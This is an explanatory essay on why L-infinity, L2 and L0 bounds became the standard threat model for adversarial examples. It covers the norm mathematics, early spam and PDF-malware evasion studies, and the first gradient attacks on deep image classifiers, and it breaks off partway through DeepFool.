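# How L-infinity, L2 and L0 Bounds Became the Default Adversarial Threat Model

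## What the L-infinity, L2 and L0 bounds allow an attacker to change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers who study such inputs start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. For images, most of them subtract the original image from the altered one and limit the size of the difference. They usually measure that size in one of three ways: L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel; L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change; or L0, the number of pixels that changed.

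A model is robust only relative to such a limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes both the measure and the limit in its definition of an adversarial example. The same altered image can therefore be an adversarial example under one bound but not under another.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of numbers. A greyscale image has one coordinate per pixel, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a vector of 784 coordinates. A colour image has three coordinates per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so limits on changes to these values are often written in papers as fractions such as 8/255.

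The classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest-scoring one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes an attack in which the attacker holds the parameters fixed and searches for an input that raises the same loss.

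The gradient g of the loss with respect to the image guides this search. It has one entry per coordinate, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. An entry of −4 means brightening the pixel by a tiny amount t lowers the loss by about 4t, so the attacker darkens it instead. The attacker's total change is the perturbation δ. The model receives x + δ, which must still be a valid image with every coordinate between 0 and 1.

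### Three measures of a perturbation

For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a perturbation with n coordinates is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the square root of the sum of squares, the ordinary length of a vector. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm equals that absolute value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

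L0 does not fit the formula, since 1/p has no value at p = 0. The name comes from dropping the outer exponent and letting p shrink towards 0. Each non-zero term then tends to 1 while each zero term stays at 0, so the sum becomes a count of the coordinates that changed. This count is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation must double its norm, whereas doubling a perturbation that changes ten pixels leaves the count at ten.

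In a colour image, L0 can count either the pixels that changed or the individual colour values that changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, because they don't consider it meaningful for an attacker to be able to change one colour of a pixel but not another. Counting colour values instead can give a figure up to three times as large for the same image.

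One perturbation of a 784-pixel image of a digit shifts every pixel by 0.1, which adds a faint haze. Another shifts only ten pixels, each by 0.8, which produces ten specks.

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze: all 784 pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 |
| Specks: ten pixels by 0.8 | 0.8 | about 2.53 | 10 |

The haze has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and the specks have an L2 norm of 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5. The haze is smaller by a factor of eight in L-infinity, while the specks are smaller by a factor of 78 in L0 and slightly smaller in L2. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the haze, an L0 limit of ten allows only the specks, and an L2 limit of 2.8 allows both. We can't tell from these figures which change a person would notice first.

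The set of all inputs within a given distance of the original is a norm ball, and its radius is the attacker's budget, ε. For an image with two pixels, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides of length 2ε, and the L2 ball is a disc. With a budget of one pixel, the L0 "ball" is a cross made of two lines through the original image, one for each pixel, that span the allowed range from 0 to 1. For an image with 784 pixels, the square becomes a hypercube, the disc becomes a solid high-dimensional ball, and the cross becomes a collection of flat pieces, one for every set of pixels that the attacker might choose.

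The square and the disc are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the shape. The cross is not convex, because the midpoint between a change to one pixel and a change to the other is a change to both, which a budget of one pixel forbids. An L0 attacker therefore has to choose which pixels to change, and there are more than 10²² ways to pick ten pixels out of 784.

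The difference between the cube and the sphere also grows with the number of pixels. The cube's corners are 1.41ε from its centre for a two-pixel image and 28ε for a 784-pixel image. With ε = 0.1, the corners of the 784-pixel cube are therefore at an L2 distance of 2.8 from the original image, though the centre of each face is only 0.1 away. No L2 budget reproduces the L-infinity bound, because an L2 ball large enough to contain the whole cube would also let an attacker turn seven pixels from black to white, a change with an L2 distance of √7, or about 2.65.

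### Smallest change or fixed budget

Once researchers have chosen a measure, they can pose the attack in two ways, which Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, set side by side. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to the classifier giving a wrong answer on x + δ

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside the ball:

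maximize loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label. In both cases a targeted attacker, who wants one particular wrong answer, replaces the general aim of an error with that answer.

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack gives a success or a failure. Over a test set, the successes and failures determine the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Minimum distances also give the robust accuracy at every budget, since one only has to count how many fall below each ε. Finding minimum distances with a fixed-budget attack takes more computation. Dong and colleagues run the attack repeatedly on each image and use binary search to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds.

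Solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible for neural networks, so practical attacks approximate. Their errors make the model look more robust than it is, because a weak minimum-norm search overstates the distance to the nearest mistake and a weak fixed-budget search overstates robust accuracy. Only a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's answer, gives a lower bound on robustness.

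Published definitions use one formulation or the other. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) define an adversarial example by the minimal perturbation, but concede that the perturbation is not always minimal. Zhao accepts any misclassified point within the radius. The difference matters in practice because comparing two defences at a single radius does not establish which is more robust. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that the ranking of two defences under the same attack could change with the budget, ε.

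### The best perturbation of a linear score

For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much each bound lets an attacker change the score. Let the score of an image x be s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the original image was. Suppose for now that the attacker wants to raise the score and that pixels don't have to stay between 0 and 1.

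Under an L-infinity bound, each coordinate may change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker should change each one by the full ε in the direction that raises the score. The best perturbation is δ = ε sign(w), where sign replaces every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1. It raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁.

An L2 bound limits the sum of the squared changes to ε², so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. The attacker therefore changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight, with δ = εw/‖w‖₂, which makes w·δ equal to ε‖w‖₂.

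An L0 bound limits how many pixels change but not how far, so the gain would be unlimited if pixel values didn't have to stay between 0 and 1. Within that range, a pixel with a positive weight can rise by at most 1 − xᵢ, and a pixel with a negative weight can fall by at most xᵢ. The attacker multiplies each pixel's maximum change by the absolute value of its weight and changes the k pixels with the largest products. If the maximum change is the same for every pixel, these are the k pixels with the largest absolute weights.

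The L-infinity and L2 results are cases of a general rule. For any p from 1 to infinity, and any vector g,

max g·δ over all ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε equals ε‖g‖ᵣ, where 1/p + 1/r = 1

The Lr norm is the dual of the Lp norm. L-infinity and L1 are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that no perturbation can do better. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the perturbation that attains the maximum, with g as the gradient of a network's loss:

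δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖ᵣ)^(r−1)

At r = 1 the exponent is zero, so only the sign of the gradient remains. At r = 2 the expression is the normalized gradient. The limit as r goes to infinity corresponds to an L1 bound, which limits the sum of absolute changes, and the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient. If several coordinates tie for largest, the attacker may divide the budget among them in any proportion, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes. The rule does not extend to L0, which has no dual because it is not a norm.

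The gradient g = (3, −4, 0, 1) has an L1 norm of 8, an L2 norm of √26, or about 5.10, and a largest absolute entry of 4. For the L0 case, we assume every coordinate can move by c.

| Bound | Best perturbation | Gain g·δ |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, budget ε | ε × (1, −1, 0, 1) | 8ε |
| L2, budget ε | ε × (0.588, −0.784, 0, 0.196) | about 5.10ε |
| L1, budget ε | ε × (0, −1, 0, 0) | 4ε |
| L0, two coordinates | c × (1, −1, 0, 0) | 7c |

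ε stands for a different quantity in each row, so the last column does not rank the attackers. With ε = 0.1, the L-infinity perturbation gains 0.8, and its L2 length is 0.1 × √3, or about 0.173. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.173 gains slightly more, 0.88. Any comparison across norms depends on how one matches the budgets.

For a linear model, the duality rule also solves the minimum-norm problem. The distance from x to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is |s(x)| divided by ‖w‖ᵣ. If the weights are (3, −4, 0, 1) and the score is 0.4, the boundary is 0.05 away in L-infinity and about 0.078 away in L2. In L0 it is one coordinate away, provided the second pixel can rise by 0.1.

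Over a small enough distance, a smooth loss is nearly linear, even though the neural network is not: loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that a signed gradient step under the L-infinity bound and a normalized gradient step under the L2 bound both come within an error of order ε² of the maximum loss, so halving ε cuts the error to about a quarter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from 2014, is a single signed gradient step.

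Over larger distances, the gradient changes. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the best perturbation satisfies the same formula, but with the gradient taken at x + δ instead of x. Since δ then appears on both sides of the equation, a single step is no longer enough to find it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving back into the ball if a step has left it. For L-infinity, this means clipping each coordinate to the allowed interval, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε.

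### A choice the mathematics leaves open

These calculations show why norm bounds are convenient, but not why L-infinity, L2 and L0 became the usual choices. The duality rule works for p = 3 as well as for p = 2, although returning a point to the ball takes more computation for p = 3, and the rule does not cover L0 at all. Lyu and colleagues considered the whole family of Lp norms in 2015 and preferred L2. They used the rule to turn training against perturbations into ordinary training with an added penalty, ε times the dual norm of the gradient. They considered the penalty from the L-infinity bound "unnatural" because it treats directions unequally, and they saw little appeal in the penalty from the L1 bound because it acts on only one direction.

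An attacker also doesn't have to stay inside a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues list alternatives: small rotations and translations, displacements of pixels, and any change that barely alters the internal activations of VGG, an image-recognition network. Shifting a sharply drawn digit sideways by one pixel can be a large perturbation by all three measures, even though the digit looks the same. The lecture notes call the choice of permitted changes domain-specific, then use the L-infinity ball for the rest of the lecture. In *Adversarial Robustness*, the slides for a 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter call the choice of which perturbations to allow "an important question (that we put aside)".

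Serban and colleagues doubt that security requires small perturbations. They argue that in most deployments nobody inspects the input, and that a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove it. They find small perturbations easier to justify in the study of robustness, where a worn sensor should not upset a model's answers. Zhao defends the norm ball as a way to make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible, not as a theory of what people perceive as similar.

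An attacker could be limited by cost, effort, what a viewer notices or what a camera can record. Researchers instead settled on limiting the largest change to any pixel (L-infinity), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) or the number of pixels changed (L0). The reasons are historical and go back to spam filters, before anyone had attacked a deep network.

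## Before 2013: attack costs and distance limits in spam and malware detection

Early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that scores an email by the words it contains. They worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and payoffs.

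In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer incurs a cost for each feature of an email he changes. A feature is a measured property, such as whether a certain word appears. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The spammer earns a payoff when a spam email gets through, so he looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that fools the filter and makes them only if they cost less than the payoff. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer won't alter his emails so much that they no longer help sell his product.

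A naive Bayes filter adds up one term per feature and blocks the email if the total score exceeds a threshold. Each possible change has a cost and lowers the score by some amount, and the spammer needs the lowest-cost combination that brings the score down to the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution method. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole numbers and used dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller versions of the problem. If every change has the same cost, the spammer can make the most effective changes first.

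### The fewest changes that get a message through

Suppose a filter adds the weights of the words in an email and blocks any email that scores above 1. A spammer's message contains "free", "winner" and "click", and he can add three words common in legitimate mail.

| Word | Weight | Possible change | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +2.0 | remove | 2.0 |
| winner | +1.5 | remove | 1.5 |
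| click | +1.0 | remove | 1.0 |
| meeting | −1.8 | add | 1.8 |
| thesis | −1.2 | add | 1.2 |
| regards | −0.6 | add | 0.6 |

The message scores 4.5, so its score has to fall by at least 3.5. No single change lowers it that much, but removing "free" and adding "meeting" brings it down to 0.7, so the minimum is two changes. A spammer who can only add words needs all three additions, which bring the score down to 0.9.

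The answer is different again if some changes cost more than others. Suppose removing "free" costs 3, because the sales pitch depends on it, and every other change costs 1. The two-change solution now costs 4. The spammer does better by keeping "free", removing "winner" and adding "meeting" and "regards", which costs 3 and gives a score of 0.6.

Each feature in this example is 0 or 1, depending on whether a word is present, so every change has size 1. The L1 distance therefore equals the L0 count of changed words, and the L2 distance is the square root of that count. An L-infinity limit is of no use for such a filter because the distance is 1 whether the spammer changes one word or all of them. A limit below 1 would forbid every change, and a limit of 1 would let him rewrite the whole email.

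Dalvi and colleagues tested their attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the spammer's payoff for each missed spam message at 20. In the first scenario, he could only add words, at a cost of 1 each, which limited him to 20 words per message. In the second, each added character cost 0.1, which limited him to 200 characters. In the third, he could replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each. The filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack. It missed all 481 in the first scenario, 477 in the second and 408 in the third. A filter designed to anticipate these attacks missed 93, 94 and 164 respectively.

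The 20-word budget came from the assumed payoff, and Dalvi and colleagues offered no evidence that a missed spam message is worth 20 added words. They counted words because they assumed that the original email had content the spammer was unwilling to change, so he would only add to it.

### Searching for the cheapest evasion without seeing the filter

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic. Their attacker can only send test emails and observe which ones the filter blocks. They asked whether he could still find the cheapest email that gets through, or one nearly as cheap, in a reasonable number of tests. They defined the cost of an email x as

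cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − b₁| + a₂|x₂ − b₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − bₙ|

where b is the email the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. This is a weighted L1 distance. Lowd and Meek justify it by the spammer's interests: b makes the best sales pitch, every change weakens it, and removing the product's name would probably weaken it more than removing most other words.

If features can take any value, the lowest-cost way past a linear filter is to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. If features can only be 0 or 1, Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-hard. When all features cost the same to change, their algorithm still finds a solution costing at most twice the minimum. It starts from a legitimate email and repeatedly undoes one of its differences from the spammer's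 preferred message b, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter lets the result through.

When all words have equal weight, the attack cost is the number of words changed. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that equal weights are "less expressive", but say they make some problems tractable. They also had a second reason to count words, which is that a spammer may want to change as few as possible.

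They tested the method on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the attack needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 test emails to get past the naive Bayes filter, and 10 word changes and 119,000 test emails to get past the maximum entropy filter. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the test emails to 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but raised the word changes to 34 and 12. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's answer (16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy).

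The largest successful attack changed 761 words. Lowd and Meek's cost function ranks such an email as worse for the attacker than one with ten changes, but still allows it because they set no maximum.

### A fixed number of deleted features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary delete up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. This is an L0 bound with an extra restriction, since an L0 attacker could set the chosen features to any permitted value. On an MNIST digit, which is white on black, the adversary can erase parts of the strokes but can't draw new ones.

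Globerson and Roweis wanted classifiers that did not depend too heavily on a few features, because those features might be missing later. Pixels in a camera can fail, and a word such as "hurricane" may be a good sign of spam in the training emails but absent from later ones. Globerson and Roweis limited how many features the adversary could delete because deleting all of them would leave nothing to classify, not because of the cost to the adversary.

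For a linear classifier with weights w and a correct label y of +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is correct. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to this sum, and deleting the feature removes its contribution. The worst deletion therefore takes away the K largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis trained the classifier to minimize its loss after this deletion:

minimize over w: ½‖w‖₂² + C × (the sum over training examples of the largest loss from deleting K features)

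The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The problem can be rewritten as a quadratic program, which standard software solves exactly. The robust-optimization papers of 2017 also minimized a worst-case loss, but they took the worst case over a norm ball.

Globerson and Roweis tested this classifier on pairs of MNIST digits, with 50 training images per digit. Its error rate rose more slowly than that of a linear support vector machine (SVM) as they deleted more pixels, up to 150. They deleted these pixels at random, which made the test milder than the training. They chose K by trying several values and keeping the most accurate on held-out images with the same number of missing pixels, rather than by estimating what an attacker could do. For telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing, the best value was 25.

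They also published pictures of the worst deletions for K = 50, in which a five looks much like a three and an eight much like a five. A person would notice these changes and might misread the digit. This was acceptable because the limit was not meant to keep the changes invisible.

### Gradient descent within a maximum distance

Most of this earlier work relied on linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients to attack non-linear ones as well, including neural networks. Their classifier gives each input a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

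minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. Biggio and colleagues used what a later survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), calls projected gradient descent (PGD), here with steps that lower the score instead of raising a loss.

Lowd and Meek, like Dalvi and colleagues, had looked for the lowest-cost evasion. Biggio and colleagues instead limited how far the attacker could change an input and minimized the classifier's score within that limit, because a defender who moves the threshold slightly can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary. They called the choice of distance "application specific" and wrote that it should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the changes. In spam filtering, for example, a limit on the number of changed words would preserve the message's meaning.

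In their first experiment, which they called a toy example, an attacker altered an MNIST 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. They measured the change by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Each pixel could change by up to 255 grey levels, and they limited the total to 5,000. This limit allows an attacker to turn about 19 pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 by about six levels each. They didn't explain how a change in grey level would disadvantage an attacker or why the limit should be 5,000.

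Biggio and colleagues' second experiment used the same distance for malicious PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file, where a keyword marks a type of embedded object. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy because the format allows new versions to be appended to an existing file. They therefore required every count to stay the same or increase. Under this rule, the L1 distance is the number of keywords added, and d_max is the most the attacker may add.

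A distance limit alone would have treated removing a keyword as no harder than adding one, so it would have allowed files that no longer worked. Biggio and colleagues noted that most earlier studies let the attacker change any feature and limited only the number or total cost of the changes, whereas many real applications have stricter constraints.

They trained and tested detectors on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files, and raised the number of keywords the attacker could add from 0 to 50. With 5 to 10 additions, the attack almost always got past a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attacker kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next most useful one.

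A non-linear SVM was harder to evade, and neural networks initially seemed much more robust. The networks' apparent robustness came largely from a weakness in the attack. For many malicious files, the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often against the neural networks.

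The attacker did not need to know the detector's parameters either. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files labelled by the real one, then attacked the substitute. Without the added term, the resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it.

### From the attacker's cost to invisibility

In these attacks on spam and malware detectors, distance represented the attacker's effort or the damage to the attacker's message, and the rule against removing keywords kept the malware working. The changes didn't have to be imperceptible, because a recipient doesn't have the original spam email to compare with the altered one, and a malicious PDF only has to open and run.

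Cost is harder to apply to a digital image, because a program can change every pixel as easily as one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked deep image classifiers and kept the changes small because a change too small to see does not normally alter what an image shows. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the sensor to record. In both papers, the distance limit was meant to keep the correct label the same, and no longer measured the attacker's cost.

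Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues, who built on their paper, cite the work on evading spam or malware detectors. The closest method that Szegedy and colleagues mention, in a paper with 13 references, is hard-negative mining, which retrains image detectors on the examples they get wrong. The missing citations don't prove that either group was unaware of the earlier work, but nothing in the references suggests that the distance limits for images came from the earlier cost models. Carlini later admitted that he had missed earlier work too.

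*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes the 2004 and 2005 spam papers as pioneering and credits Biggio and colleagues with anticipating the discovery of adversarial examples against deep networks. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, follow-up work also applied their formulation to images. However, the first two papers on deep networks had already justified small changes without mentioning attack costs.

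## 2013 to 2015: L2 distance in the first attacks on deep networks

Two photographs of the same car from different angles can differ at almost every pixel, yet a deep network may label both correctly. A common explanation was that deep networks generalize far beyond their training images. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this explanation rests on a simpler assumption, that the network is also right in a small region around each training image. They described this region as a ball of radius ε around the training image x. If ε is small enough, the network should give the correct class a high probability at every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε, where r is the perturbation (δ in many later papers).

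In this form, the assumption hardly depends on whether one uses L2 or L-infinity. Every L2 ball contains a smaller L-infinity ball around the same image, and vice versa, so if the assumption holds for one norm, it holds for the other at some radius. It depends more on what counts as "small enough". If a network's scores change continuously with the pixels, some ball of correct answers surrounds every image that it clearly gets right, and only the size of the ball is in question. Szegedy and colleagues used visibility as their standard and searched for invisible changes that altered the network's answer.

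### The smallest change that reaches a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l for an image x and posed a minimum-norm attack:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier and m is the number of coordinates. Because the first condition is hard to handle directly, they replaced it with a loss that falls as the network grows more confident in l:

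minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation r counts in the minimization. When c is too large, the best r is close to zero and the image keeps its label, while a c that is too small gives the image the label l but changes it more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore ran a line search, solving the problem for different values of c and checking the label each time. They describe this as a search for the minimum c, but since c multiplies the size of the perturbation, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it gives an approximation.

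They solved each problem with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm. *L-BFGS-B*, by Zhu, Byrd and colleagues, provides a widely used program for problems whose only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each variable, such as the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1. L-BFGS usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent because it also uses curvature, meaning how the gradient changes from place to place. It estimates the curvature from its last few steps, without storing the full table of second derivatives.

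Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, rebuilt the attack and explained why its optimizer is practical for this problem. Training a network adjusts up to hundreds of millions of weights, whereas the attack adjusts only the pixel values, of which there were 784 in an MNIST digit and 146,523 in a colour photograph. In their version the constant multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation, so they wanted the smallest constant that worked. They started from a tiny value, doubled it until the attack succeeded, and then repeatedly halved the interval between a value that failed and one that succeeded. Each trial required a full run of the optimizer, which they sped up by starting from the previous perturbation.

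### A missing subscript and a missing argument

The penalty term c|r| has single bars and no subscript, so the formula alone does not identify the norm. L2 is the natural reading, because the original problem minimizes ‖r‖₂ and Szegedy and colleagues report their results as root-mean-square distortion, which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. Later descriptions of the attack write the term as a squared L2 norm, including those in Carlini and Wagner's paper, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), and the documentation of *Foolbox* (2017), a package of ready-made attacks.

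Squaring the L2 norm does not change the solution to the constrained problem, since the shortest perturbation also has the smallest squared length. It does change the penalty version, because the two norms have different gradients. The gradient of the L2 norm is undefined at r = 0 and has the same magnitude everywhere else. The squared norm is smooth, and its gradient gets smaller as r shrinks. The same value of c can therefore produce different perturbations under the two formulas, although a search over c is meant to find the same minimum.

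Szegedy and colleagues give no argument for L2 over any other norm, and they may not have considered others. Convenience is a plausible reason for the choice. Gradient-based optimizers work well with a squared L2 penalty. L-infinity is harder for them because its gradient involves only the pixel that has changed most, and L0 provides no useful gradient because the number of changed pixels stays the same when an already changed pixel changes slightly more. L2 also matched their analysis of how far a small input change could move the network's output. They bounded this movement using the largest singular value of each layer's weights, which is the most that the layer can stretch a vector's L2 length.

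### How small the changes were

On MNIST, the average minimum distortion ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the classifier. These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel. For a 784-pixel image, the L2 distance is √784 = 28 times larger, so 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6. Shifting every pixel by about 15 of the 255 grey levels produces that distance, while changing two pixels from black to white produces a slightly smaller one, about 1.4.

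The lowest figure, 0.058, came from a network with two hidden layers of 100 units that misclassified fewer than 2% of test digits. The highest, 0.14, came from a linear classifier that was trained to keep its weights very small and misclassified a fifth of them. A large distance to the nearest error therefore doesn't guarantee a good classifier. In the extreme case, no perturbation can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

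Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. On adversarial digits with a distortion of about 0.06, accuracy was zero. Before any clipping to the valid range, the noise had an L2 length of about 28, roughly 16 times the length of the adversarial perturbations. The errors therefore had to depend on the direction of the change as well as its length.

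The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew the same conclusion in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, his slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, although he gives the standard deviation of the noise as 0.1. David Choi, a member of the group, wondered whether the effect was a general feature of very high dimensions, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so most points are near a boundary. Shalizi suggested trying the attack on a support vector machine, though Biggio and colleagues had already published such an attack the year before.

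For AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255. This is about a ninth of the lowest MNIST figure, but the L2 length is larger, at about 2.5, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Raw L2 distances are therefore hard to compare between images of different sizes.

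*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the attack. The mean distortion over 900 MNIST examples was 0.089 for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, compared with 0.065 for a network of the same shape in 2013. For VGG16, an ImageNet network, it was 0.0107 over 112 examples. These figures depend on how each network was trained and how well the optimizer searched.

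An average over pixels also doesn't show how unevenly the attack changes them. Tabacof and Valle measured the excess kurtosis of their perturbations, a statistic that is zero for Gaussian noise and rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. It averaged 17.6 for a convolutional network on MNIST and 6.5 for OverFeat, an ImageNet network.

They then added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each classifier to test how easily the images would lose their wrong labels. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to remove the wrong labels completely. The errors therefore fill whole regions next to the correctly classified images, and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation is the distance from a correctly classified image to the border of such a region.

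### Average distance as a property of the classifier

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* used distance mainly as evidence that invisible changes could cause errors. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used it to define robustness. For a classifier with two classes, they defined robustness, ρ_adv, as the average over all images of the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that switches the image's label. They discussed the choice of norm in an appendix.

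This average resembles the margin of a support vector machine, but the margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest training point, whereas ρ_adv averages over all points. ρ_adv also ignores the true labels. If the classifier already gets an image wrong, Szegedy and colleagues count the distance to an error as zero, while Fawzi and colleagues still count the distance to a change in the predicted label.

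They used an example to argue for measuring distance. Each image contains one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels, without using the direction of the line. Its robustness, ρ_adv, is √d × a, where d is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels and a = 0.01, that is 0.28, and the attacker only has to shift every pixel by 0.01. No linear classifier that classifies these images perfectly has a higher ρ_adv. The short distance shows that the classifier depends on a faint cue, which its accuracy doesn't reveal.

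Fawzi and colleagues also offered an explanation for the result with random noise. They proved that, for a linear classifier, the ratio between the length of random noise it tolerates and the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation is proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. An adversarial perturbation points straight at the boundary, while random noise spreads its length over all d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of it points that way. For MNIST, √d is 28, which roughly fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that noise 16 times as long as the adversarial perturbations caused errors on about half the digits.

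Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues cited Dalvi and colleagues' spam paper, but they set it aside as a study of attacks that manipulate the learning system, for instance by planting malicious training data. That description does not fit the paper's spammer, who altered his own emails after the filter had been trained. Fawzi and colleagues' new measure did not include the cost of an attack.

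### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the measure to deep networks with many classes. The L-BFGS attack was too slow for this on large datasets, because it solves a series of optimization problems for every image. They started from a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, for which the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. The boundary is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the shortest way to it is the perpendicular:

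r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

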